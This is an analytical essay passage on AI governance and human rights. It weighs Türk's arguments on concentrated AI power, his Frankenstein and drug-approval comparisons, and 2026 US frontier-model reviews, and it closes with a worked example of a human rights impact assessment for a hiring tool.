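Türk continued that argument in New Delhi. He noted that some companies have bigger budgets than some smaller countries, and hoped that in five years power over AI would no longer lie with "a handful of companies in North America". Eight days later, in Geneva, he told the Human Rights Council that "AI is about power" and is therefore inherently tied to human rights. By September he was speaking of "a handful of men" with almost unlimited power over AI, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. In November 2026 he called global AI governance "almost mediaeval", Kitson (2026) reports in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*.

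Over that year the argument developed from a complaint about wealth into one about democracy. A few companies decide how the most widely used AI systems behave, and these systems increasingly affect what people read, whether they get a job and how officials treat them. People did not elect the companies' owners and cannot vote them out. If no law restrains the owners either, everyone else has to rely on the owners' goodwill. In the speech that Kitson covered, Türk responded to talk of the chances that AI will bring down civilisation by asking, "who decides what chances we take?"

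The facts mostly support him. In the same speech he cited five technology companies that own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. They rent much of it to other firms, so owning it is not quite the same as controlling AI, but those firms then depend on the owners. His phrase about North America is too narrow. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 100 companies, most of them in China or the United States, accounted for 40 percent of private investment in research and development. It also found that nearly 120 developing countries had almost no part in global discussions about AI, as CoinGeek reported.

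The comparison with national budgets is accurate, since the largest technology companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research alone, more than many small states spend in total. But a large budget does not give a company a state's powers, such as taxing or imprisoning people. Its wealth matters because it can outspend a small government in any dispute, and because the government may be unable to check what the company tells it. Türk's own office, whose budget is shrinking, faces the same problem.

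It is less clear how much of the harm is due to concentration. Concentration made things worse in Myanmar, where one company's ranking decisions affected almost everyone online. But a small firm can sell a biased recruitment tool, and anyone with a decent computer can make sexual deepfakes with a freely available image model. If hundreds of companies in dozens of countries built powerful AI, power would be more evenly spread, as Türk wants, but regulators would have far more companies to supervise and more assessments to check. His aims of sharing AI development more widely and controlling it more tightly are compatible, but he has not explained how to pursue both at once.

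The other difficulty is that governments can themselves be the abusers, as in Myanmar, where the state planned the killings. In the 27 February speech that UNOG recorded, Türk described an "authoritarian playbook" of vague laws in the name of national security, criminal charges for peaceful criticism, propaganda and censorship, and he named a long list of countries. Many of the same governments would have to write and enforce the rules for AI, and some would welcome a legal reason to control what a technology company's chatbot says about the president.

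Türk answers that human rights prevent the powerful, whoever they are, from doing whatever they want. This is consistent, and it explains why he calls for rules based on rights and not simply for more regulation. His answer works where courts can overrule ministers as well as companies, but elsewhere an AI law may only move power from companies to ministries.

In that speech he also proposed more public and widely shared investment in AI for the common good, with incentives for companies to benefit people. This is one way to weaken the hold of a few firms without giving censors a new tool, though he did not say who would pay.

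### Shelley's novel and its readers

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. Victor Frankenstein, a student, secretly builds a living creature out of parts of dead bodies. On the night it wakes, he is so horrified by its looks that he runs away. The creature teaches itself to speak and read and tries to make friends, but people beat it. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend", it tells Victor when they meet in the Alps. By then it has killed his little brother, and a court has hanged a servant for the murder. Victor knew she was innocent but said nothing because he expected people to think him mad.

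There are no rich corporations in this story, and nobody suggests that a law would have helped, so it has little to do with Türk's November argument. It is closer to his February one, although Victor's problem is more that he refuses to think about what he is doing than that he lacks knowledge. The hanging of the servant is perhaps the most useful episode for anyone interested in AI and human rights, because an innocent person suffers when the only one who knows how the harm came about keeps quiet. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm for no good reason may be in a similar position.

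The novel contains a sort of impact assessment. The creature asks for a female companion, and Victor agrees to make one. Halfway through the work, he asks himself for the first time what might go wrong. She might be even more vicious than the first creature, she has not promised to stay away from people, and the two might have children who would threaten humanity. He tears her to pieces. Victor has assessed the risks at the design stage, much as Türk recommends, and decided not to build. His assessment comes too late to prevent the creation of the first creature, which takes revenge by killing Victor's best friend and his bride.

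The French sociologist Bruno Latour drew a different lesson from *Frankenstein* in *Love Your Monsters* (2011), an essay about technology and the environment. He thought Frankenstein's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", not that he made it. Latour argued that people should look after their technologies as parents look after their children, even when the technologies turn out badly.

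In Latour's reading, Victor's worst failure was abandoning the creature after making it. This reading suits human rights due diligence better than it suits Türk's formula, which stops at marketing. Facebook came close to this kind of abandonment in Myanmar. Most AI companies, however, constantly update their products and earn money from them, and this continued involvement causes some of the harm. Latour also gives no guidance on when to refuse to build something, which was the point of the ban Bachelet proposed.

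The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov disliked the comparison. He was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he pointed out that knives have handles and stairs have banisters, and said that engineers would build safety into robots too. His own robots obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people.

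Asimov would have objected to Türk's Frankenstein image but hardly to his demand for human rights impact assessments, since an assessment at the design stage helps identify which safeguards are needed. Asimov's confidence in engineers is harder to share today, because developers train AI models on huge amounts of data and cannot install a law in them the way he imagined. Even in his stories, the laws keep producing results that nobody wanted. In November 2026, according to Kitson, Türk proposed giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task", an idea that resembles Asimov's laws. The Declaration does not settle what a model should do when one person's free expression conflicts with another's safety.

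The case against the metaphor is that it directs people's fear at the machine. Howitt, who attended the Geneva forum and had wondered whether it would just fan fears about AI, wrote that Türk had described AI as a "Frankenstein's monster" with the power to manipulate and distort. Türk had said that AI could become one without safeguards, and that its "exploitation for purely political or economic benefit" can manipulate and distort. Howitt left out both the condition and the people doing the exploiting. Newspaper readers are likely to do the same, since even an experienced writer on business and human rights did.

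The image also draws attention away from ordinary systems, such as programs that rank job applications, which may affect more people's rights than any robot. It leaves out the workers behind AI too, because Victor works alone. At a side event of the forum, a content moderator from Portugal described watching about a thousand videos a day, some showing people trying to kill themselves, and applying rules 40 or 50 pages long. That harm occurs while people are making and running the product, even if the product works well later.

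Türk's defenders can reply that the image puts the blame on the right party, because Frankenstein is the monster's maker, and anyone who builds something powerful must answer for what it does. The image also attracts attention. The news agency's report led with that one sentence from a speech that had also covered fossil fuels, migrant labour and a treaty. Türk's office can use the publicity, since its main tool is persuasion.

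But the defence depends on people knowing the book, and many know only the 1931 film, in which Frankenstein's assistant drops the healthy brain he was sent to steal and takes a criminal's instead. The trouble therefore appears to come from a faulty part.

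## Türk's comparison of AI with new medicines, February to July 2026

Türk has supported his demand for impact assessments by comparing AI with medicines. In the New Delhi interview he told Sharma that drug testing can take a long time because a company has to identify the risks of a new product before selling it. He opened a speech in Geneva in July 2026 with the same comparison. The comparison supports a stronger measure than the one he asks for, because a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell, whereas an AI company that has assessed its own product can release it whatever the assessment found.

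### The speech of 7 July

Türk spoke at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on the sidelines of the AI for Good summit, according to United Nations' *Geneva / AI Safety Accountability* (2026). He told the delegates that a new drug goes through trials, review and authorisation that can last 10 to 15 years. Many drugs fail, and mistakes still happen. "Are we taking the same care with artificial intelligence?" he asked, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

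Türk listed mass surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children, and recalled how powerful players had delayed action on climate change by casting doubt on the science. He also compared people who face AI systems with K., the land surveyor in Franz Kafka's *The Castle*, who spends the novel trying to understand an authority he can never reach.

Türk called for regulation guided by human rights, with due diligence and impact assessments as "essential" parts of it. He also said that human oversight should involve an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to alter or stop a system.

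Türk rejected the objection that regulation stifles innovation. "It is not a trade-off", he said, because people trust medicines, cars and aircraft thanks to their safety standards. For medicines, the claim that there is no trade-off goes too far. Ten years is a long wait for someone who is ill now, and a drug regulator always has to weigh the danger of approving a bad drug against that of holding back a good one. He could have made the more defensible argument that the delay is worth it.

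His three industries are also regulated differently. In the United States, an aircraft maker needs official approval of its design, but a car maker certifies its own cars, and the regulator can order a recall later. An AI law modelled on the American rules for cars would let the company decide whether to release its system.

### How a drug gets approved

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests to find toxic effects and a safe starting dose. In the United States, it then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object before the first volunteer takes the drug. Trials in people follow in three phases. The figures below are typical but vary a good deal by disease.

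| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | Is it safe, and at what dose? | about 60 percent |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work? | about 35 percent |
| 3 | several hundred to several thousand | 1 to 4 years | Does it work better than a placebo or the existing treatment? | about 60 percent |

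Beasley reported in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (2026) that regulators approve only around 12 percent of drug candidates and that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on testing in humans. Drug makers are often wrong about their own products. The head of Novartis had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year for a muscular dystrophy drug, but the drug missed its goal in a late-stage trial in 2026. Without that trial, Novartis might have sold the drug believing that it worked.

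The drug's maker bears the burden of proof. Since 1962 American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works for its stated use, as well as evidence of safety, and the FDA can refuse a drug without proving that it is harmful. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held back thalidomide without such proof by repeatedly asking for better safety data. The drug never went on general sale in the United States. In countries that sold it, thousands of babies were born with malformed limbs.

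Regulators continue to monitor medicines after approving them. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so companies must report problems that emerge once a drug is on sale, and regulators can demand new warnings or withdraw it. The system still sometimes fails. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

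### How frontier models reached the public in 2026

American developers of frontier AI tested their own models and decided when to release them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking, and gave only a few partners access to it. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that companies had until then chosen their partners themselves.

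After Mythos alarmed the White House, American policy seemed for a few weeks to be moving toward treating AI models like new medicines, as in Türk's comparison. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, wanted developers to release future models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A draft executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump delayed signing because he feared losing the American lead over China, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

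Trump signed it on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. By comparison, the FDA has 30 days just to consider whether a drug's first human trial may start.

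The order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. David Sacks, who had led Trump's AI policy, cited this to calm fears of an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the same section nevertheless provides for a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

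On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model related to Mythos that passed certain risky queries to another model or left them unanswered, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

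Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

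On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, the day after Türk's speech.

### Is it licensing?

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases. Critics disagree. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, making the framework "voluntary" in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a system of involuntary preapproval.

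The critics are right that the government's request changed what the public could use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned open access and called the limited launch "bad news". The legal basis is weaker, since a binding permit system would need support in an existing statute or a new law from Congress, as the legal journal Just Security explains. Rozenshtein considers export controls a plausible basis for restricting a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. He finds it far from clear that the controls cover a foreigner who only uses the model over the internet.

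It has little in common with FDA approval, though. Developers have no public standard to meet, and outsiders cannot check the decision. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it an "almost vibes-based system" and said nobody had hired the experts it needed.

Officials finished the framework in early August but decided to keep it private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It reportedly requires high-security storage during the 30 days, limits on employees' access to the model and detailed logs of who uses it (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). These are sensible precautions against theft, but they don't protect a job applicant or a teenager whom the finished product might harm. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still secret in October.

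### Where the comparison holds

A popular chatbot, like a common medicine, can reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare harm. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 becomes dangerously dependent on it, 10,000 people are affected. A test with a few hundred volunteers would very likely miss the problem. The reasons for testing medicines in large trials and monitoring them after sale apply to AI with little change.

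The maker also knows more than the buyer. A patient cannot judge a pill by looking at it, and a school cannot judge a tutoring program from a demonstration. The developer has the test results and the complaints, and a financial reason to play them down.

AI developers may not understand their products either. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister who spoke after Türk in Geneva, said that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to understand their algorithms. This matters less than it may seem, because testers can study a model's effects on its users without knowing how it works, just as trials measure a medicine's effects on patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

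Türk could have said more about consent. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the risks and may leave at any time. At the opening of the Geneva dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). People who decline to use a chatbot themselves often cannot avoid an employer or welfare office that uses one on them.

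### Where it breaks down

Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. Doctors can prescribe it for something else, but the stated use gives the trial something to test. A general-purpose model has no specific stated use. One person may use it for a tax return and another for a cyberattack, and no trial could cover everything its customers will try.

The comparison fits AI products with a narrower purpose much better. A British review found the country's rules for healthcare AI inadequate and proposed "L plates" for new systems, like the signs learner drivers display, pharmaphorum reported in *UK review recommends 'L plates' for new healthcare AIs* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations, including continuous monitoring after deployment, according to pharmaphorum's *UK backs all health AI proposals in commission report* (2026). In Geneva,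 Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, described a proposed law that would require companies to prove a chatbot safe before children could use it. In both cases a regulator knows who the users are and roughly what could go wrong.

AI also changes too fast for trials of the usual length. OpenAI's flagship model was GPT-5.5 on 15 June, and the company previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Even a one-year trial would often produce findings about a model that most customers had stopped using. Developers can run many tests in days or weeks, but they can't test that quickly how a chatbot affects a child over several years.

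Before a drug trial starts, researchers choose a measure of success, such as survival after five years. There is no agreed equivalent for a model's effect on human rights. Seghrouchni doubted that anyone could measure, or even perceive, how an algorithm manipulates a child's psychology. Even in cybersecurity, where success is comparatively easy to test, the dispute over Fable involved a government and a developer disagreeing about how serious a single flaw was.

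Even with agreement on measurement, drug regulation and the Guiding Principles would differ in principle. A regulator may approve a cancer drug that kills a few patients if it saves many more. Under the Guiding Principles, a company cannot make up for violating some people's rights by doing good elsewhere. Finding jobs for thousands of people therefore does not excuse a recruitment tool's discrimination against disabled applicants. A patient who accepts a dangerous drug at least hopes to benefit from it, whereas the rejected applicants bear the harm while others benefit. Türk adopts the drug regulator's caution, but he could not accept its practice of weighing total benefits against harms without giving up part of his own standard.

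A drug's side effects fall mostly on the person who takes it, although antibiotic resistance is an important exception. AI harms many people who never use the product, so a trial of an image generator that followed only its users might miss the harm to others. Sima Bahous, head of UN Women, told the Geneva session that almost one in four of the women activists, human rights defenders and journalists her agency surveyed had experienced AI-assisted online violence, and that 41 percent of all the women who responded censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse.

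### What an impact assessment lacks

Drug regulators require evidence and can refuse approval. Türk demands only the evidence, and leaves the company to gather it. A developer whose own assessment finds a severe risk can still launch the product, because the Guiding Principles give nobody the authority to stop it. They also don't require anyone to check the assessment, whereas FDA reviewers examine a drug company's data themselves and may reach a different conclusion.

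The American arrangement of 2026 has almost the opposite fault, because officials stopped a product without a public test that its maker could have tried to pass. They also looked only at security, while a human rights impact assessment covers discrimination, privacy and harm to people who never use the product. A regulator could combine the two if it required the assessment, checked it and had the power to refuse the product based on it, much as the FDA uses trial data. Türk did not propose this in either February or July. He wanted an official overseeing a system's use to have the power to stop it, but he did not explain whether that official would work for the company or for someone independent of it.

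Bahous went further in the same session. She compared AI with food, medicine, aircraft and electrical goods, and said nobody should deploy it without mandatory safeguards.

### Proposals for an approval agency

In *AI Needs UN Oversight*, published by Project Syndicate in 2024, the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger had already called for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations. It would protect human rights and help decide which AI products may go on the market. This proposal comes closest to what Türk's comparison implies, but it is also the least likely to happen soon, because governments would have to give a UN body a power over companies that they have never given the High Commissioner.

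Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower proposal on 10 June 2026, two days before the government shut down his company's models. He wanted qualified outsiders to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could block or withdraw any model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he based the proposal on aviation. The main advantage of his list is that it is short enough for an agency to test, but a model could pass all four tests and still discriminate against women or invade people's privacy.

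The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules. It would consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model if the government had to disclose its use of that power and companies could go to court. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

### Cost, delay and control

The most common objection is delay. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on frontier models could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. OpenAI complied with the government's request but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

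GPT-5.6 was delayed by about two weeks, far less time than a drug trial takes. China is also a poor example of a country without controls, because its government already decides which AI products its citizens can use, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. Chinese developers have still advanced quickly. The objection is stronger where a developer publishes a model's weights. A regulator can order a drug off pharmacy shelves, and Anthropic could switch off Fable because it ran on servers the company controlled, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. If American approval took many months, some users would turn to models that no American agency had examined.

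The cost of approval would probably fall hardest on small firms. Many small drug companies sell or license their experimental drugs to large ones because they cannot pay for phase 3 trials. A similar approval system for AI could strengthen the handful of companies whose power Türk wants to reduce. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance.

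Lawmakers can limit how much an approval rule favours large firms. They could apply it only above a high threshold of capability, where training a model already costs far more than most companies can afford, and waive fees, as the FDA does for a small company's first application. The secret American framework favours large firms more than an open one would, because newcomers cannot prepare for a test they have never seen. Participants such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft know the rules, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

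From a human rights perspective, political control is a more serious worry, because an official who can block a chatbot's release can demand changes to its answers. The James Madison Institute fears that American vetting could resemble Chinese censorship. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that secretly gives one party early access to a powerful model before an election. Amodei himself asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

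Narrow, published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. They would work reasonably well for a test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Writing such criteria for disinformation, one of the harms Türk lists most often, would be much harder because the regulator would have to judge what a model may say.

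## How to assess an AI product's effect on human rights, from design to sale

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) published its *Human Rights Impact of AI Assessment Toolkit* (2025) two months before Sharma interviewed Türk in February 2026, so companies that wanted to follow his advice already had instructions. UNDP wrote it for public authorities, companies and civil society groups, and formally launched it in Istanbul on 5 March 2026. UNDP describes five steps: planning the assessment, identifying possible effects on people's rights, deciding which risks are most urgent, working out how to reduce them, and then monitoring the system and reporting on it.

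Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, designed the assessment model in UNDP's toolkit and tried it out at a workshop with start-ups in Tbilisi, according to Politecnico di Torino. He writes in *The UNDP has launched the first international methodology for assessing the impact* (2026) that he worked on it with UNDP for two years. The word "first" in the title is debatable, because a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published guidance for digital products in 2020. Mantelero's description of the toolkit as ready to use is better supported. It includes a questionnaire on whether an organisation is prepared, a model for the assessment itself, a technical manual for beginners and a trial version of an online form.

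None of the three methods is binding. They share most of their steps with each other and with the four-stage framework that Global Partners Digital (2026) published for digital public infrastructure, such as state-run identity and payment systems. The methods differ more on how to combine ratings and on whether a product's benefits should count in its favour.

### The system and its setting

Suppose a developer has built a tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. Before releasing it, the developer tests it on applications from 5,000 men and 5,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool passes 1,500 of the men (30 percent) and 1,050 of the women (21 percent). The women's pass rate is 0.70 times the men's, and 450 more women would pass if their rate matched the men's.

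The assessment team starts by writing down what the tool is for, how it works, where employers will use it, what data went into it and how far people are involved in its decisions. The last point is easy to neglect, but a recruiter who also reads the rejected applications will catch some of the tool's mistakes, which would otherwise be final.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds "zero questions" about whether the system should exist. The team considers whether an existing process could do the job better, what risk AI would add, whether there are enough good data and staff to control that risk, and how people might misuse the system. A firm with forty applicants a year will probably conclude that it doesn't need the tool. If the system is unlikely to affect anybody's rights, the team can end the assessment here, because the Council of Europe did not want to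 put harmless software through the full procedure.

### Who could be harmed

The team then lists the groups the tool could affect and the rights at stake for each. For a hiring tool, these rights include at least equality, privacy and the right to work. Deleting applicants' sex from the data does not make the tool fair, because other details in an application, such as a career break, can be enough to disadvantage women. *Phase 3* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), the part of the Danish guidance on analysing impacts, gives the example of a property company that uses an algorithm to rank candidates by predicted success. The algorithm's makers kept it from sorting people by protected characteristics, but it learned from the company's past hires and recommended only men from the ethnic majority.

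UNDP describes a real case in which examining the affected groups changed a product. The Catalan Data Protection Authority evaluated a system that uses medical images to predict how cancer patients will respond to chemotherapy. The assessment treated all the patients as vulnerable and found risks to their rights to health, non-discrimination and privacy. Most of the training data came from European hospitals and clinics, so the predictions might be less accurate for patients of other origins. The remedy was to add data on non-European patients, tell doctors about the tool's limits and disclose how its makers had obtained the data. An overall accuracy figure could have hidden the problem, because non-European patients were a small part of the data.

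Harms are harder to identify when nobody has used the product yet. To help with this, Kernell and Veiberg include a technique from BSR, the consultancy that assessed Facebook in Myanmar. The team picks a plausible future development, works out its direct and then its indirect consequences, and compares them with a list of human rights. BSR's example is a world full of self-driving cars, in which a car could lock in a passenger wanted by the police and then call them. The car's makers might not otherwise consider arbitrary arrest a risk of their product.

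The developer of the hiring tool could consider what would happen if most large employers in a city bought it. If one employer's copy wrongly rejected an applicant, the other employers' copies would reject that applicant for the same reason. No employer would notice, since each would see only its own applicants. The Council of Europe advises teams to look for such cumulative effects, including those of different systems that serve the same purpose.

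### Consulting the people concerned

Kernell and Veiberg insist that a company discuss severity with the people it may harm or with organisations that represent them. The Council of Europe is less strict, recommending that a team include people who are especially at risk or have little influence over the system, but letting it decide whether and how to consult. It also suggests that team members consider how their own background limits what they notice. This takes almost no effort and may be useful for, say, a team of young engineers who have never been out of work.

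The stricter rule is better for a system that decides about people. The test of the hiring tool shows that fewer women pass, but not why. Women who returned to work after raising children might tell the developer that recruiters often hold career breaks against them, and the developer could then check whether the tool does the same. Disabled applicants and trade unions would probably raise other problems that the test was not designed to find.

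Consultation also has limits. Kernell and Veiberg mention users who believe a social network is hiding their posts when the posts are just unpopular. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, as when people feel safe because a platform promises to anonymize their data, but someone could still identify them. Rejected applicants, too, usually don't know how the tool treated other people. A company therefore has to take people's accounts seriously and also test the system.

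### Rating the harm

All three methods include a step for ranking harms. Kernell and Veiberg offer the most concrete system, in which assessors grade each of the three parts of severity (scope, scale and irremediability) from A, the most severe, to C.

A harm gets an A for scope if it affects more than 20 percent of the people in the area concerned or more than half of an identifiable group. It gets a B if it affects more than 10 percent of those people or between 10 and 50 percent of the group, and a C if it affects fewer. It gets an A for scale if people could die or suffer serious damage to their health, and a B if they lose access to basic necessities, including education and a livelihood. It gets an A for irremediability if the damage is difficult or impossible to repair, a B if repair is possible but not easy, and a C if repair is easy.

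Suppose the developer finds that the hypothetical tool marks applicants down for career breaks. The developer removes that rule and repeats the test. The men's rate stays at 30 percent, and the women's rises to 28.5 percent.

| | First version | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Women who pass, out of 5,000 | 1,050 | 1,425 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Women missing at the men's rate | 450 | 75 |
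| Scope, as a share of all women applicants | 9 percent: C | 1.5 percent: C |
| Scale | B, because a livelihood is at stake | B |
| Irremediability | B, because some interviews can still take place | B |
| Likelihood | almost certain | uncertain |

The grades are the same for both versions, although the change removed five-sixths of the gap. Scale and irremediability stay at B because losing a fair chance at a job is as bad for each of the 75 women as for each of the 450. Scope stays at C because both figures are below 10 percent of the women who applied.

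The scope grade also depends on how the team defines the affected group. If it counts only the 1,500 women who would have passed at the men's rate, the first version gets a B because 30 percent of them lost out, and the changed version gets a C because 5 percent did. If it counts every woman a biased system judged, the first version gets an A. Kernell and Veiberg want teams to find out who the people behind a small percentage are, but they let the choice of group depend on context. A company could choose the group that makes its product look best, so it should publish the counts along with the grades.

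The Council of Europe measures size differently. It gives a hiring system with about 10,000 applicants a year as an example of a "moderate" number of people, and a health insurer's system covering 1.2 million as an example of a "large" number. The invented test has 10,000 applicants, so it counts as moderate before and after the change. If 120 employers of that size bought the tool, it would count as large.

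The two versions differ most in likelihood. A tool that treated men and women alike would almost never produce the first version's gap of 450 by chance, but it would produce a gap at least as large as the second version's 75 in about one test in ten. The developer therefore cannot tell yet whether any bias remains. In a test with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, a fair tool would produce the same difference in rates, or a larger one, only about one time in fifty.

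### Why multiplying the scores is risky

Many companies rank harms by rating each one's severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two numbers. This method is simple, but it can rank the most severe harm low if that harm is unlikely.

The invented tool stores applicants' home addresses, and a leak could help a violent man find a former partner who has gone into hiding. The team rates this risk 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood. The tool also often misreads foreign diplomas, so applicants have to send them again and some miss a deadline. The team rates this problem 2 for severity and 3 for likelihood. Multiplying the ratings gives 6 for the diplomas and 4 for the addresses, so the company deals with the diplomas first, even though an address leak could get someone killed.

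The problem is that the scoring treats labels as quantities. A 4 means only that a harm is worse than one rated 3, and nobody has shown that a death is exactly twice as bad as a missed deadline. If the team labelled its four levels of severity 1, 3, 10 and 30 instead, the addresses would score 30 and the diplomas 9, which would reverse their order without any change in the facts.

Kernell and Veiberg avoid this by ranking harms by severity first. They consider likelihood only when a company faces several severe harms and cannot deal with them all at once. Under this rule, the leaked addresses come before the diplomas, however likely each harm is. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA has a weaker safeguard. It lets teams use numbers, a matrix or plain judgement, and only suggests that any formula take account of grave harms to few people as well as slight harms to many. A team that multiplies its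 scores could therefore say it had followed HUDERIA.

Ranking by severity also has a drawback, because people can always imagine another disaster. Kernell and Veiberg list four factors from OHCHR's B-Tech project that help a team judge likelihood: whether anyone has a motive to misuse the product, whether they have the skill, whether its developers understand human rights well enough to design the danger out, and whether local laws make misuse more or less likely. A violent former partner has a motive, but his ability to obtain the address depends on the security of the database, which the company can test.

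### Choosing what to do about it

The Council of Europe ranks measures against harm in four levels. Avoiding the harm is best, followed by reducing it. If the harm has already happened, the company should try to restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them where nothing else works.

The developer can easily choose the best option for the addresses, which is to avoid the harm by deleting them. A tool that selects people for interviews does not need to store where they live, and nobody can steal addresses that have been deleted. Removing the rule on career breaks is also an attempt to avoid a harm, though the second test leaves some doubt about whether it fully worked. A recruiter could reduce any remaining harm by reading a sample of the rejected applications every week.

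If an employer had already used the first version for a year, it could run the old applications through the corrected tool and invite the women it had wrongly rejected to apply again. Many of the jobs would be filled by then, so the employer might have to pay compensation. That would be hard to arrange if the women had never learned that software had rejected them. The Council of Europe therefore advises organisations to keep records of a system's effects and to give people information they can use in a complaint.

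Measures can also have side effects. The corrected tool passes 2,925 applicants instead of 2,550, and an employer with no time for 375 more interviews may raise the pass mark for everyone. Nobody has tested the tool at that higher mark, so the developer should do so before telling customers that the problem is solved. It should also check groups such as older women or disabled men, because equal pass rates for men and women can hide a large difference within either group.

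### Deciding whether to go ahead

Once the company knows what the measures can achieve, it has to decide whether to release the product. The methods differ on how to treat benefits in that decision. The Council of Europe advises a team to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, though it recognises that some uses are incompatible with human rights whatever their benefits. Kernell and Veiberg want to keep benefits separate from harms because they fear that companies will use the benefits to distract from the people they hurt. For example, a maker of surveillance technology might claim a "net benefit" from less violent crime while the police wrongly arrest members of ethnic minorities.

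A company has reason to consider a product's benefits at the start, since a product that helps nobody should not expose anybody to risk. But Kernell and Veiberg's rule is better for a hiring tool, because the applicants it wrongly rejects do not share in the benefits.

Weighing benefit against harm makes more sense when the same people stand to gain and lose. UNDP reports that a Croatian school wanted to adapt lessons to each pupil using a system based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The system would have used grades, behaviour and learning styles, and health data for pupils with disabilities. With the country's data protection agency, the school identified six rights at stake, including dignity and education. An inaccurate profile might in effect label a child as less able. The school considered ways to reduce the danger but decided that the possible harm outweighed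 the benefit, and dropped the plan.

The developer of the invented tool should not release the first version. It could reasonably offer the second to a few employers in a pilot, provided it collects enough results to find out whether the remaining gap is real.

### Design, rollout and marketing

Changes are easiest to make at the design stage, because no customer depends on the product yet. The developer decides then whether to build the system at all and which data to use. It also has to plan for human control. The Council of Europe recommends giving people the means to review or override decisions, keeping records for tracing what happened, and setting limits that stop the system from exceeding its purpose. A recruiter, for example, cannot overrule a hiring tool's rejections if its designers never made the rejected applications visible.

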